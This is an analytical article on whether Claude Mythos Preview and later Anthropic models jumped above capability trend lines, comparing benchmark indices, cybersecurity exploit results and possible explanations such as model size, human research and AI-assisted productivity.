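Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, so part of the lead could come from catching up with rivals.

*How good is Mythos?* tested Claude Mythos Preview against the trend by using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmark results in Anthropic's system card to estimate the model's score on the public index. It then compared this estimate with the scores of the best models from all developers.

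| Index and comparison | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models | about 152.5 | about 161 | about 5 |
| Public index, all developers | 155.2 | 160.4 | 1 (range −1 to 3.7) |
| Public index with some benchmarks replaced or added | 155.2 | 161.5 | 2 (range 0.3 to 4.5) |

Most of the five-month lead therefore disappears when the comparison includes other companies. This is partly because Opus 4.6 scores higher on the public index, so Mythos Preview's gain over it is smaller.

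The lead also depends heavily on which benchmarks one considers.

| Benchmark | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro (a newer and harder test of the same skill) | about 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 1.2 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | about 0 |

The ten-month lead on SWE-bench Verified is the least trustworthy. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found about 82 of them flawed, for example because the tests rejected correct solutions. Mythos Preview solved 93.9 percent of the 500, so it failed only about 30. Even if all of those were flawed, it passed more than 50 other flawed problems.

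Memorised answers are one possible explanation for the improvement. Anthropic says memorisation is not a primary reason, but its own detection method gives higher probabilities of memorisation for SWE-bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-bench Pro's problems were chosen to reduce this risk. So either SWE-bench Pro is more contaminated than people thought, or the detection method is unreliable.

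Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, shows why a large rise in a score may not put a model far ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools, more than ten points above the previous record. Scores on this test were rising so fast that the gain put it only about five weeks ahead of the trend.

The estimates on the public index could overstate the lead. They date every other model from its general release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement, when ordinary customers could not use it.

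### A larger jump in cybersecurity

The strongest evidence of a jump is in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

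A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had put the cybersecurity lead at less than one month and found GPT-5.5 just as good. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement partly to early tests that used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed an attack on a simulated industrial network in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed that attack.

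The other reason is that several of the early benchmarks were almost too easy. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known software faults, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 81.8 percent. *How good is Mythos?* presented this small gap as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that the best models had essentially reached the benchmark's practical limit, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague. In July Anthropic dropped CyberGym because it no longer separated the best models. The later estimate is more convincing because it includes newer tests hard enough to show a difference, although a few of these tests account for much of the lead.

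Epoch AI's result mostly concerns writing exploits, programs that use a known weakness to take control of other software. It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding weaknesses. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious weaknesses in April than their 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing offered partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that budget.

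Curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, is a useful comparison because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One hard case isn't conclusive, but it suggests that spending explains a good part of the rise.

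A model can make a large jump in one skill but only a small one overall. For example, if exploit writing made up a tenth of the tests in a hypothetical index, a model seven months ahead on those tests and one month ahead on the rest would be 1.6 months ahead in total. Tomasik describes the same dilution for an economy with many components.

A moderate general improvement can also cause the narrow jump. Writing an exploit takes many steps, and a model fails if it gets stuck at any of them. ExploitBench divides the work into 16 measurable abilities and tests models on 41 weaknesses in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Anthropic published the following results in July.

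| Model | Average abilities shown, out of 16 | Complete exploits in about 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 10.8 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 10.1 | 99 |

Mythos 5 showed about twice as many abilities as Opus 4.8 but completed 66 times as many exploits. If Opus 4.8 is the baseline, Mythos 5 gained far more than all earlier steps combined in complete exploits, but slightly less in abilities.

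Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes any skill the model has at them to general improvement. If this is right, a company may produce a sudden jump in a narrow skill without having had any new idea about that skill.

### Explanations for the jump

The obvious possible explanation is a larger model. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its extra size. Anthropic's system card gives neither the model's size nor its training compute. Mythos Preview cost four to five times as much per token as GPT-5.5, which is consistent with a very large model, but companies also set prices for other reasons.

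On the public index, a tenfold increase in training compute raises scores by about 15 points. If Anthropic's index responds similarly, using only 2.4 times as much compute as the trend implied would explain all 5.8 points.

Anthropic credits human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped much with the advances it could identify. It calls this its most direct evidence and the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it gave some outside reviewers more information.

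The gain may come from both research and model size, since some methods improve results only in large models. Without an ablation of Mythos Preview or a published account of its training, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

Help from earlier AI models is the least likely explanation for this jump. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But the model could not have contributed much to its own development, and the models that could have helped were weaker. Anthropic also followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real but was smaller than people first thought or different in kind, and sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

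The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would not double the pace of progress. Cotra calculates that it would make progress about 1.5 times as fast if better methods normally account for half of progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. METR suspects that the fourfold figure was too high.

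Finally, the choice of benchmarks and the comparison with Anthropic's own models may have enlarged the jump. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable set could make the model look better or worse. The lead on the public index is much smaller, so these two factors probably account for more of the five months than any new idea does. They explain the cybersecurity results much less well, because Epoch AI used tests from many organisations and compared models from several companies.

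None of the explanations makes it plausible that Mythos Preview's new ideas contributed more than all earlier research combined. Even if new ideas had supplied all 8 points of its lead over Opus 4.6, that would be only about a quarter of the 31 points gained since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which itself depended on decades of earlier work.

### A higher line with the old slope

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 and its main public rivals on several important benchmarks but trailed Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the earlier trend line, which is within the margin of error.

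This suggests that whatever improved Mythos Preview was not yet in the Opus models. It is only weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview could speed up research, because Opus 4.7 came too soon to benefit much.

Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests. Mythos 5's score fell from 161.3 in July to 159.5 in September, although the model had not changed. The table therefore compares models only within the same version of the index.

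| Version of the index | Scores |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Opus 4.7: 154.1; Opus 4.8: 155.5; Mythos Preview: 158.3 |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview: 158.9; Mythos 5: 161.3 |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5: 161.3; Opus 5: 162.1 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5: 159.5; Opus 5: 160.7; Mythos 5.1: 162.0 |

In the September version, the newer model, Mythos 5.1, scores 1.3 points higher than Opus 5. Comparing its September score with Opus 5's July score would make it look slightly worse. The May version is the roughest of the four because Anthropic used only 11 benchmarks to place Opus 4.8.

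Mythos 5 is the best early test of whether progress had accelerated. Anthropic released it on 9 June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, together with Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

| Slope after Mythos Preview | Expected gain in nine weeks |
|---|---|
| Old line, 13.6 points a year | 2.3 points |
| Slope with the bend at Opus 4.5, 28.8 points a year | 5.0 points |
| Slope with the bend at Opus 4.6, 67.4 points a year | 11.6 points |
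| Measured gain | 2.4 points |

The measured gain matches the old slope almost exactly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models concludes that progress was following the same line as before, shifted upwards by the earlier jump. The steepest slope seems wrong, but a doubled slope is harder to rule out because the two scores have wide, overlapping confidence intervals. METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, though the tasks were too easy to show the model's limits.

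Opus 5, released in July, was the first Opus model clearly above the old line, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Within about three and a half months, the lead was no longer limited to the Mythos models. If Opus 5 is a smaller model, as the company's naming suggests, extra size alone can't explain the higher scores. Anthropic may have carried over better methods, or trained the smaller model partly on the larger one's output.

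By September, Anthropic described the jump as "a one-time event" that had raised the trend line without permanently speeding up progress. Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after roughly three months. That is about 10 points a year, if anything slightly slower than the old trend. Its improvement was also uneven. In METR's tests, it did markedly better than earlier public models at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, possibly because its training had included similar tasks. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument.

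Anthropic's September conclusion seems to conflict with METR's finding two months later that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Part of the difference arises because a single jump raises the average slope of any period that contains it. If a jump adds 5.8 extra points in the middle of a year, the slope ratio for that year is about 1.4 when comparing only the first and last scores, and about 1.6 when fitting a line through evenly spaced models. That is close to the ratio for Anthropic's released models, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends largely on its internal models.

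The effect is hardly visible in the field as a whole. On the public index, Claude Fable 5 was less than a month ahead of the existing trend in June 2026.
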